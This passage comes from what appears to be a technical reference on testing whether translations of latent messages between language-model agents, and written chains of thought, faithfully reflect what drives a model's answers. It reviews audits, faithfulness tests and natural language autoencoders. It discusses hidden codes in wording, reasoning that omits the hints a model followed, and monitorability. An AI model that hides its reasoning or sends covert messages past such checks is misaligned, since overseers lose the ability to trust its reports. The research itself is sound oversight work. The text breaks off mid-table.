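A measured difference of 0.4 points doesn't rule out a larger real difference that the experiment was too small to detect. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen margin in either direction. They set the margin at 2.8 points before seeing the results, because LatentMAS's average reported gain over a text-based version was 2.8%. All seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark passed. In one of them, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the true message had a small but detectable advantage of 1.52 points. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, they detected no advantage but couldn't establish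 equivalence.

Two checks support this result. Random caches reduced accuracy almost to zero on nearly every benchmark, so the receiver was not ignoring its cache. On GSM8K, only 7 of the 500 mismatched messages came from a question with the same answer, so they weren't supplying correct answers by accident. But 2.8 points is a fairly generous margin. Only two of the seven intervals would fit within a one-point margin, and several of the gains that Zou and colleagues report on individual benchmarks are smaller than 2.8 points.

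School mathematics and random registries differ in many ways besides whether the receiver needs help. To isolate the effect of needing help, Cheng and colleagues repeated the registry task with the correct registry written in the receiver's prompt. The receiver then answered all 500 questions correctly, whether it had the true cache or a mismatched one. The same message had earlier been worth about 89 points but now made no measurable difference, although perfect scores could hide some minor interference.

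A gain over a single agent also doesn't show that latent messages helped. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts of LatentMAS's earlier agents but removed their latent steps. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 72.9% to 79.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 64.2% to 81.6% for Qwen3-8B, with the largest differences on code.

Baselines also vary between studies. For Qwen3-8B on MedQA, Zou and colleagues report 53.0% for a single agent and 75.3% for LatentMAS, while Yang and colleagues report 75.3% for a single agent and 66.0% for LatentMAS. The settings weren't identical, but LatentMAS appears to gain 22 points in one study and lose 9 in the other, which is a good reason to compare arms only within the same experiment.

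### Three channels on the same task

A receiver that needs a message may still not get anything useful from it. Cheng and colleagues repeated the registry task with C2C's merged caches and with KVComm, which passes on the cache from selected layers only, here 11 of 36. Qwen3-8B was the receiver throughout, and the table gives its average accuracy:

| System | True | No private facts | Mismatched | Zeroed |
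|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24.3% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

KVComm conveyed a little of the registry. Zeroing its message hurt performance no more than the other controls did, so zeroing alone would have given about the right answer. With C2C, Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts, yet zeroing the message still lowered the score by 17 points. An experimenter with only that comparison would have concluded that the receiver was using the content.

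Each of these results comes from one configuration. C2C's published tests hardly cover this pair of models, and its merging network was trained on natural language, not random strings. But rewriting the registry as prose didn't change the result.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, C2C raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.44 points, and replacing the messages with mismatched ones reduced that gain by only 0.42 points. Stronger senders also made little difference. The whole system's accuracy rose by 3.5 points across senders whose own accuracy on a general-knowledge test differed by about 30 points.

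### Five measures and a split that hides nothing

Zhang and Emu audited LatentMAS with a control that Cheng and colleagues didn't use. Besides no message, the current message and one from another question of similar length, they had the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. From these they derive five measures, the first three of which adapt the signaling and listening measures of Lowe and colleagues:

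| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message, and whether the sender's own answer is correct | Whether the message contains information about the sender |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none | Whether having a message changes the predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | Its predictions with the current message and with another question's | Whether it matters which message arrives |
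| Content-attributable gain | Its accuracy with those same two messages | Whether the right content improves the answers |
| Self-substitution gap | Its accuracy with the sender's message and with its own | Whether a separate agent adds anything |

The second and third measures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They can be large even when accuracy hardly changes, because a receiver may change its predictions without improving them.

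Write $U_{\text{cur}}$, $U_{\text{oth}}$ and $U_0$ for average accuracy with the current message, another question's message and no message. The overall effect of communication is then

$$U_{\text{cur}} - U_0 = (U_{\text{oth}} - U_0) + (U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{oth}})$$

The last term is the content-attributable gain. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, with 100 questions and three runs, Zhang and Emu found

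$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

Communication seems to do almost nothing. But receiving any message lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and having the right content recovered most of the loss. The 95% intervals for both parts exclude zero. On the competition problems in MATH-500, with 60 questions and one run, the same model gained much more:

$$15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67$$

Here more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the part of the gain due to the message's content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the content could account for a negligible part of the gain or most of it.

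The results differed for the larger Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, with 60 questions and two runs, having a message added 3.96 points and having the right one subtracted 2.29, for a net gain of 1.67. On MATH-500, with 40 questions, content contributed 1.88 points of the 10-point gain, with an interval that includes zero. Zhang and Emu use a one-point equivalence margin. None of their intervals for the content or self-substitution effects on GSM8K and MATH-500 fits inside it, so they can't conclude that any of these effects is negligible.

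Both audits tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and found that the right content helps, by 5.17 points in one and 1.52 in the other. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is probably more accurate because it comes from 500 questions and five runs, though the two teams also used different questions and settings. Content seemed to matter more on MATH-500, possibly because it is harder than any benchmark in the larger audit and a receiver that struggles with a problem benefits more from help. However, that result is weak evidence because it comes from one run on 60 questions.

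On GSM8K, a message the receiver generated itself helped it about as much as the sender's message did. For Qwen3-4B, the sender's message did 2 points worse, with an interval that includes zero. A translation could accurately describe useful reasoning in such a message, but it would be misleading to say that the receiver succeeded because the sender told it how to solve the problem.

Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 showed the opposite result, with the sender's message beating the receiver's own by 10 points. But a message from another question also beat the receiver's own, by about 8 points, so the result may only mean that the receiver's own messages were bad.

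### Adding an arm for the translation

Neither audit gives the receiver a translation. The design that follows is this reference's own inference from their results.

The receiver should need the message to do the task. On MedQA, a message about the wrong patient worked as well as the right one, so a translation of the wrong message might also pass a sufficiency test. The registry task avoids this problem because neither the receiver nor the translator can guess random strings. However, if a translation lists only three of the four pairs, the receiver can work out the fourth by elimination, which hides the omission. Adding some names without signal words to the list of answers would prevent this. The experimenter should also ask about every pair in the registry, without telling the translator which question is coming.

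Wu and colleagues created a more natural task by randomly dividing the evidence for multi-step questions between two models, so that each had evidence the other lacked. The science questions in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* are similar, but the receiver could answer most of them alone, so they do little to distinguish good translations from bad ones.

Changing a fact in the sender's input, such as the planner's dock number, can test one part of a translation. In the same study, a small receiver switched to the substituted answer in 72.9% of cases after such a change, and a larger one switched every time. A translator should report the new fact too. If the receiver's answer changes but the translation doesn't, the translation has probably missed something the receiver used.

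The new arm replaces the original message with the re-encoded translation. It needs its own control, a re-encoded translation of a message without the private facts, because the encoder's format may affect the receiver. Write $R$ for accuracy with the re-encoded translation and $R_0$ for accuracy with this control. The value of the private facts then splits into three parts:

$$T - I = (T - R) + (R - R_0) + (R_0 - I)$$

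The first part is what translating and re-encoding lose. This is the sufficiency drop from the ERASER comparison, measured in accuracy. The second is what the translation's content adds, and the third is the effect of the encoder's format. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $T$ is 100%, $I$ is 24%, $R$ is 90% and $R_0$ is 20%. Then

$$76 = 10 + 70 - 4$$

The translation has conveyed most of what the receiver needed, and the format has done slight harm.

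To find out whether the encoder caused the 10-point loss, the experimenter can re-encode the correct registry and deliver that as well. The various results would then have these readings:

| Result | Probable reading |
|---|---|
| The original and the translation score high, and the controls are near guessing | The translation contains the facts that the questions ask about |
| The translation is near guessing, but the re-encoded registry scores high | The translator left out or garbled the facts |
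| The translation and the re-encoded registry are both near guessing | The encoder failed, so the translation remains untested |
| The translation is well below guessing, and the receiver gives the answers it states | The translator reported wrong facts |
| The original, mismatched and translated messages all score about the same | The receiver didn't need the message |
| The original is near guessing, but the translation scores high | The translator reported facts that the original message didn't get across to this receiver |
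| The translation scores higher than the original, which is itself above guessing | Information leaked in from the sender's context, or the receiver reads the encoder's format more easily |

The second-to-last pattern could occur with C2C if a translator worked from the sender's cache. The translation "*Invyqqz* goes with *zevrlel*" would correctly describe what the sender knew and would be useful for checking the sender's honesty, but it would be false as an explanation of what the receiver did.

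The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the message. When Cheng and colleagues ran LatentMAS in a mode that passes on only the latest latent steps and not the cached prompts, accuracy on the registry task fell to about 3.5% with both true and mismatched messages. This isn't conclusive, because most of the outputs also became unreadable, but it suggests that the registry had reached the receiver through the sender's cached prompt. A translator that looked only at the latent steps could therefore miss the registry.

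This arm won't detect a false detail that none of the questions cover. In the registry task, the experimenter can look for invented details by comparing the translation with the four pairs the sender saw. That comparison measures how often the translator invents details about random strings, but it may do so more often with a plan about crates and docks, because it can draw on what such plans usually contain.

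Two experiments have tested something close to this arm by giving the receiver text in place of latent states. Zou and colleagues replaced LatentMAS's cache with the last 128 tokens of decoded text, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a version that used full-length text throughout scored 92.3%, so the 128-token limit may explain much of the loss. Wu and colleagues gave their receiver the sender's draft answer either as latent states or as text. The latent version did better in 33 of 35 comparisons, by an average of 5.85 points. A correct translation could score below the original latent message by a similar amount, so it is fairer to compare the translation with the sender's own text.

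LatentMAS also has a kind of translator. In its "debug mode", each agent writes a text response alongside its latent steps. People can read the text, but the next agent gets only the cache. Zou and colleagues call the text a faithful probe because its correctness usually matched that of the final answer. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. But question difficulty could produce this agreement even if neither the text nor the answer depended on the other, because easy questions tend to make both right and hard questions tend to make both wrong.

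One of their examples is a question about the price of some toys. A doll costs as much as three action figures, and a red car costs $4. The refiner's text wrongly adds the price of a car to the price of the doll. The solver does the same and answers $54 instead of $50. Zou and colleagues trace the solver's error to the refiner, but the solver was given the same ambiguous sentence and could have made the mistake on its own. An experimenter could reword the question for the refiner alone so that it gets the doll's price right, then pass the resulting cache to the solver. If the solver still answers $54, the refiner's mistake probably wasn't the cause.

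## Cutting a chain of thought short: Anthropic's 2023 tests and their use on messages

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the step-by-step working that a language model writes before it gives an answer. It can look like an account of how the model reached the answer even if it had no influence on that answer, as can the text that LatentMAS's agents write in debug mode. Since 2023, researchers have tested such reasoning by damaging it and checking whether the answer changes. A message between agents also comes before a decision, so the same tests can show how much the receiver depends on it, but learning anything about a translation of the message requires more than these tests.

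### Four ways to damage a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one algebra question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find what share of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%.

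They damaged the reasoning in four ways:

| Test | What the experimenters do | What they hope to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning after each sentence and ask for the answer at once | Reasoning written after the answer was already settled |
| Added mistakes | Have another model put an error into one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there | The same |
| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the beginning, then let the tested model continue | Information hidden in the choice of words |
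| Filler tokens | Replace all the reasoning with dots | A benefit from extra computation that the reasoning doesn't describe |

In the Huhulian example, the added mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model was clearly using its chain of thought, because it continued from 20% and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

For early answering, they recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it had with its full reasoning. If $s_n(t)$ is that share after a fraction $t$ of an $n$-sentence chain, and $w_n$ is the proportion of chains with $n$ sentences, the area over the curve is

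$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \left[1 - s_n(t)\right] dt$$

A score of 0 means that cutting never changed the answer. Higher scores mean that the model kept changing its answer until late in the reasoning. The added-mistake score works the same way, with $t$ marking where the mistake comes. These were the results:

| Task | Early-answering score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) |
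|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 2.3 |
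| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

The model relied on its reasoning most on AQuA, where reasoning also helped most. Across the other seven tasks, however, the correlation between the early-answering score and the accuracy gain from reasoning is about −0.1. Reasoning barely helped on LogiQA and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, yet it affected the answers on both more than it did on the science questions. An agent that receives a message can likewise depend on it without benefiting from it.

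Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and replacing it with dots produced no gain. Neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation seemed to explain why reasoning helped this model. Long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such input. Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could probably answer more questions without reasoning.

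Anthropic's researchers warn that passing a test does not prove that reasoning is faithful. Each test can only help rule out one kind of failure, and the researchers had no independent view of the model's actual reasoning to compare with the text. If cutting the text changes the answer, the model uses the text, but something the text never mentions may also have influenced the answer. Reasoning that the model writes after settling on an answer might still be accurate.

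### Cutting, editing and timing

Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less sure but gives the same answer. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore used log-probabilities. If $q$ is the question, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the steps and $a$ is the model's original answer, the score for cutting just before step $i$ is

$$s_i^{\text{trunc}} = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

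For a version of Qwen3-8B trained only for accuracy, the average was 3.47 on school mathematics, so a typical cut made the original answer about 32 times less likely ($e^{3.47} \approx 32$). On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the average was 0.15, so a typical cut made the original answer only about 1.2 times less likely.

Their main method instead replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject and lets the model continue. The replacement may clash with the steps around it, and the model may then react to the clash rather than to the missing step. Swaroop and colleagues argue that cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem because it leaves the remaining steps as the model wrote them. The argument is plausible, but being asked for an answer halfway through a calculation is also unusual, and they didn't measure how unusual either kind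 of input was for the model.

Swaroop and colleagues then fine-tuned models to depend more on their reasoning, as measured by the editing method. The truncation scores also rose, from 3.47 to 4.66 in the mathematics example. This suggests that the training did more than teach the models to pass one test, but they caution that all their scores are proxies and that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

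Neither method shows whether the written reasoning reveals the answer at the point when the model settles on it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for that point inside nine open models. After each reasoning step, they measured the probability of the correct answer using the "logit lens", which turns a hidden state from any layer directly into word probabilities. In one planning puzzle, a DeepSeek model gave the correct answer a probability above 80% from the first step and then wrote more than 30 further steps.

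Their timing score, the share of steps at which the internal signal and the text match on whether the answer has been reached, averaged 61.9%. They compared it with an early-commitment score, the share of questions on which the signal had passed a threshold by the middle of the reasoning. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.048, practically zero. A model that settles on an answer early and immediately writes it commits early but has good timing, so one score can't be used in place of the other.

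Li and colleagues computed the early-commitment score without cutting any reasoning, so it is only an internal counterpart of early answering. The signal also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one looks undecided. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this kind of reliance on correct answers. The signal may also follow the answer's wording more than the model's knowledge. In one problem, it stayed at zero while the model derived a lower bound of 16, then jumped to one when the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

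### Answers that bypass the reasoning

One question in *LIFT* is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral. The question includes every fact needed to answer it: happy hardcore is a kind of dance music, and funerals are sombre. A small Qwen model wrote four sensible reasoning steps and answered correctly. Replacing any of the steps did not change the probability of its answer.

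*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes this as a choice of routes. Information can go from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning $C$ to the answer $A$, or straight from $P$ to $A$. If the reasoning is complete, the prompt should reveal almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the reasoning:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In one experiment, a small model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, such as a professor's guess, that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, it followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning.

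Completeness suggests a way to check translations without an encoder, though the inference is this reference's own. A predictor uses the translation and what the receiver already knew to predict what the receiver will do. If also giving it the original message improves the prediction, the translation has left something out. The check requires many messages and a predictor that can use the untranslated originals, and a weak predictor could easily miss an omission.

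Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for hidden reliance within the reasoning. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it and estimate how much the model's prediction also depends on other earlier steps. The unfaithful share is $D_1/(D_1 + D_2)$, where $D_1$ is the reliance that the supporting steps don't explain and $D_2$ is the reliance that they do. Unexplained reliance at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but its link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. For a message, the counterpart of $D_1$ would be the receiver's reliance on content that the translation doesn't mention.

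Similar internal states don't show that a model used the reasoning either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features, to compare models that answered directly with the same models after reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median fall only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judging a translation by whether the original message and the re-encoded translation produce similar internal states in the receiver could be misleading in the same way.

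### Removing one step at a time

Truncation removes everything after a certain point, so it can't isolate a single step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a separate paper from *ICE*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer on their own. ERASER rewards a rationale that is enough by itself, whereas Basu and Chakraborty's score penalises reasoning in which single sentences are enough. The combined score is

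$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence is enough by itself, the score is $0.33 \times 0.83$, or about 0.28. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4, school mathematics | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
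| Kimi-K2.5, school mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, film reviews | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, school mathematics | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini, school mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks predicts a high score better than model size does. That complicates the 2023 finding that larger models rely less on their reasoning.

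Kimi's result shows why removing one sentence at a time can mislead. Writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 94 points, yet removing any one sentence almost never changed the answer. Redundancy could explain such low figures. If the reasoning contains two complete routes to the answer and either is sufficient alone, removing one sentence leaves the other route intact, and necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes, but two would be enough. The warehouse message that gives the dock number twice has the same problem.

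Basu and Chakraborty's sufficiency figures are also hard to interpret. In the film-review test, they instruct the model to rely on a single sentence of reasoning, but the prompt also includes the review, which most models can classify without that sentence. Errors in extracting answers from the outputs can distort the results even more. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted answers about news topics, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%. Anyone who runs these tests on agents that reply in free text should check by hand that the program identifies the agents' actions correctly.

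### Cutting the message and the translation together

All these tests damage text that the answering model reads, but the agent receiving a message never reads its translation. Cutting the message short at successive points therefore measures only how much the receiver relies on the message, and the result is the same for any translation.

The following variant is this reference's own construction. Divide the message into $n$ parts and divide its translation at matching points. Let $M_k$ and $T_k$ be the first $k$ parts of each, and let $a$ be the action that the receiver most probably takes after the whole message. The experimenter delivers each partial message and each re-encoded partial translation, and measures

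$$m_k = p(a \mid M_k), \qquad t_k = p(a \mid \text{Enc}(T_k)), \qquad G = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} |m_k - t_k|$$

A small $G$ means the translation moves the receiver towards its decision at the same points as the message does. At $k = 0$ there is no content to encode, so any gap there comes from the encoder's format. At $k = n$, the gap is the size of the translation's sufficiency drop.

Suppose a planner's message to the warehouse robot names a crate, then dock 3, then a speed, and finally tells the robot to recharge. With invented numbers, the probability that the robot goes to dock 3 might be:

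| Parts delivered | Message | Translation in the same order | Translation that names the dock first | Translation without the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| $G$ | | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The last delivery would be enough to identify the translation that leaves out the dock. The earlier deliveries show where that translation goes wrong, because the translation's curve starts to differ from the message's at the second part. For a long message, this could save a checker a lot of reading.

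Cut messages may be unlike anything the receiver was trained on. As a precaution, an experimenter could restore each one to normal length by adding the end of a different message. This adapts an experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced a reasoning step with equally long text from another example. The replacement changed accuracy by only 0.2 points at steps after the model had settled on its answer, compared with about 2 points at other steps. The added ending may itself mislead the receiver, so the partial message and the partial translation need the same one.

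### Where matching cuts fail

The translation that names the dock first is as accurate as the one that keeps the message's order, but its $G$ is more than ten times as large. Languages order information differently, and an invented code may not have separate parts for the crate and the dock. The experimenter could match the pieces by meaning instead of position, but they would need to know what each part of the message means, which is what the translation was supposed to reveal.

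The translator can also translate each partial message afresh. This removes the dependence on word order and can expose guessing. If the translator gets only the first part and writes "take the crate to dock 3" while the robot is still choosing at random, the translator probably guessed the dock. But the first part could contain information that this robot can't yet use. This is a real possibility with latent messages, since the sender may have planned the rest before producing the first hidden state.

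A reversal at the end of a message causes a different failure. Suppose the last symbol cancels everything before it, and the translator leaves it out. If the two curves differ by 0.9 at the final cut and agree everywhere else, the average gap over 20 points is only 0.045, although the translation tells a human reader the opposite of what the message means. A correct English version, such as "Do not take the crate to dock 3", puts the reversal at the beginning, so its curve could differ from the message's at most of the earlier points. The experimenter should therefore report the final gap separately and give it more weight than the average.

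The choice of cutting points can also matter. In another experiment, Li and colleagues cut the reasoning at steps where the model had already settled on its answer. The model's accuracy was then 7.8 points higher than after a random cut in the same example, but only 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. Moving every cut in a message by one part would show whether $G$ depends on the alignment.

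As with the other tests, the comparison is worth running only if the message changes the receiver's choice, and it misses invented details that the receiver ignores.

### Rewording and planted mistakes

The paraphrase test needs less adaptation. If a translation works through its meaning, a paraphrase should work equally well. An experimenter can have a separate model reword the translation, then re-encode the new version and check whether the receiver still does the same thing. If only the original wording works, the translator and the encoder may share a private code in which, for example, a comma or an odd word choice stands for the dock number.

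Lanham and colleagues hid the question from the model that reworded the reasoning, so that it couldn't steer the reasoning towards the right answer. For the same reason, a model that rewords translations shouldn't see the message or the task. The researchers also didn't reword the end of the reasoning, because it usually states the answer and would produce the same answer in any wording. A translation such as "Go to dock 3" has the same problem, because it states the receiver's action. The test will be more informative if the receiver has to work out its action from several facts. However, it can't show that those facts are true, because a false translation stays false when reworded.

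If the message is in ordinary language, the experimenter can reword that instead. A change in the receiver's behaviour would suggest that the wording carried something beyond its plain meaning, which a summary would miss. A reviewer can therefore use this test to look for hidden instructions, provided that the receiver acts on them during the test and the rewording doesn't accidentally change the plain meaning. Paraphrasing serves a similar purpose when applied to descriptions of a single model's internal states.

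Replacing reasoning with dots corresponds to sending a blank or random message, which can badly disrupt a receiver. Zhang and Emu's self-generated message is a better test of whether extra computation explains the benefit.

In the mistake test, the experimenter changes "dock 3" to "dock 1" in the translation and re-encodes it. The robot should then go to dock 1. If it still goes to dock 3, the encoder may have leaked the original dock from the sender's context, or the robot may go there by default. A receiver that reasons before acting may also correct the new dock if it conflicts with the rest of the translation. Swaroop and colleagues saw models do this with their own altered reasoning, so a planted mistake should be consistent with the text around it.

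If the robot does go to dock 1, it uses that detail when someone supplies it, but the original message may not have contained it. Suppose a translator invents "the north aisle is blocked". Changing "north" to "south" might well change the robot's route, and the invented detail would then pass the test.

Planted mistakes are probably more useful for checking the tests themselves. An experimenter can start with correct translations of messages whose content is known, then remove an order from some, change a dock number in others and add a false detail to the rest. Counting how many of each kind a test detects gives separate error rates for omissions, substitutions and inventions. A person should check the planted mistakes first, so that a test isn't penalized for failing to detect a mistake that was never introduced. Lanham and colleagues estimated that their mistake generator produced a plausible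 mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of its attempts may have failed.

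## Natural language autoencoders: judging a description by whether the original can be rebuilt

Most of the tests so far need an encoder that can turn a translation back into a model's own numbers. Anthropic has trained something close to one, although it works on a single model's internal states rather than messages. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have one model describe an internal state in English and another rebuild the state from the description alone. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the more of the original's information the description must have carried. Levy and colleagues had suggested a similar round trip for learned symbols but left it to future work.

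### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the describer (or "activation verbalizer"). It reads a fixed prompt in which a hidden state from a middle-to-late layer replaces one token, then writes four or five short snippets about that state. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original hidden state.

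Write $h$ for the original state, $z$ for the description, $\hat h(z)$ for the rebuilt state and $\bar h$ for the average state. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the rebuild is no better than guessing the average state, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. All states are first scaled to the same length, so their original length doesn't affect the score.

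Both models train on the rebuilding error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones that led to better rebuilds more likely. This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the describer's output degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each state, and they penalise the describer for drifting from that style. After this warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

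Natural language autoencoders are the closest working example of a round-trip test for a translated message. They need no human-written reference translations, and nobody has to decide in advance which behaviour to measure. They also avoid part of the difficulty with erasure tests. Because the autoencoder rebuilds the state from the description, an experimenter can delete a clause and see how the rebuilt state changes.

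The reader in an NLA is a model trained only to reconstruct hidden states, not an agent with a task. Its errors show what information it needs from the description, which may differ from what the original model used. An NLA also describes one hidden state at a time, while Interlat's compressed messages contain eight and a KV cache is far larger. The describer writes about 500 tokens per state, so translating a long cache this way would take a great deal of compute.

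### Rewording, deleting and editing a description

The FVE is a kind of sufficiency score, because it measures whether the description alone is enough to rebuild the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the score depended on hidden signals in the wording, much as Lanham and colleagues had done by paraphrasing written reasoning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow over training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but compression also removes content.

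The erasure test deletes one claim at a time and measures the increase in rebuilding error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the score depends on how close a claim is to the right region of the model's internal space, and that true claims score better because they are usually the closest. A description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor. This fits the difference in scores between related and unrelated falsehoods, which would score the same if only truth mattered.

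For Opus 4.6, about 64% of the descriptions' claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes instead of single claims in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. That advice works for an investigator looking for leads. In one exercise, an automated auditor with an NLA found a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the data that had caused it, compared with less than 3% without an NLA. But the advice would be of little use to someone checking orders to a warehouse robot, who needs to know that a delivery is going to dock 3, not just that the message is a delivery instruction.

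All these accuracy figures are for claims about the text the model had read. Claims about its reasoning are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some by intervention. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's real state:

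$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the edit changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Replacing the original state with the rebuilt, edited one is closer to what happens when a receiver gets a re-encoded translation. This replacement didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Claude Haiku 3.5's, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A description can therefore be good enough to steer a model when its effect is amplified, even if the rebuilt state is a poor substitute for the original.

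In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included the fact that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steering the model with the difference made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but say the same result would occur if the state only represented the task's instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the setup is brittle and doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

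### Descriptions that are false but rebuild well

A follow-up experiment on Qwen2.5-7B asked what happens if the describer starts out with false statements. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, summarises the results. Instead of sensible summaries for the warm start, Claude wrote nonsense that was related to each text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The experimenters then trained the NLA on rebuilding error as usual and had another Claude model judge the describer's claims:

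| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
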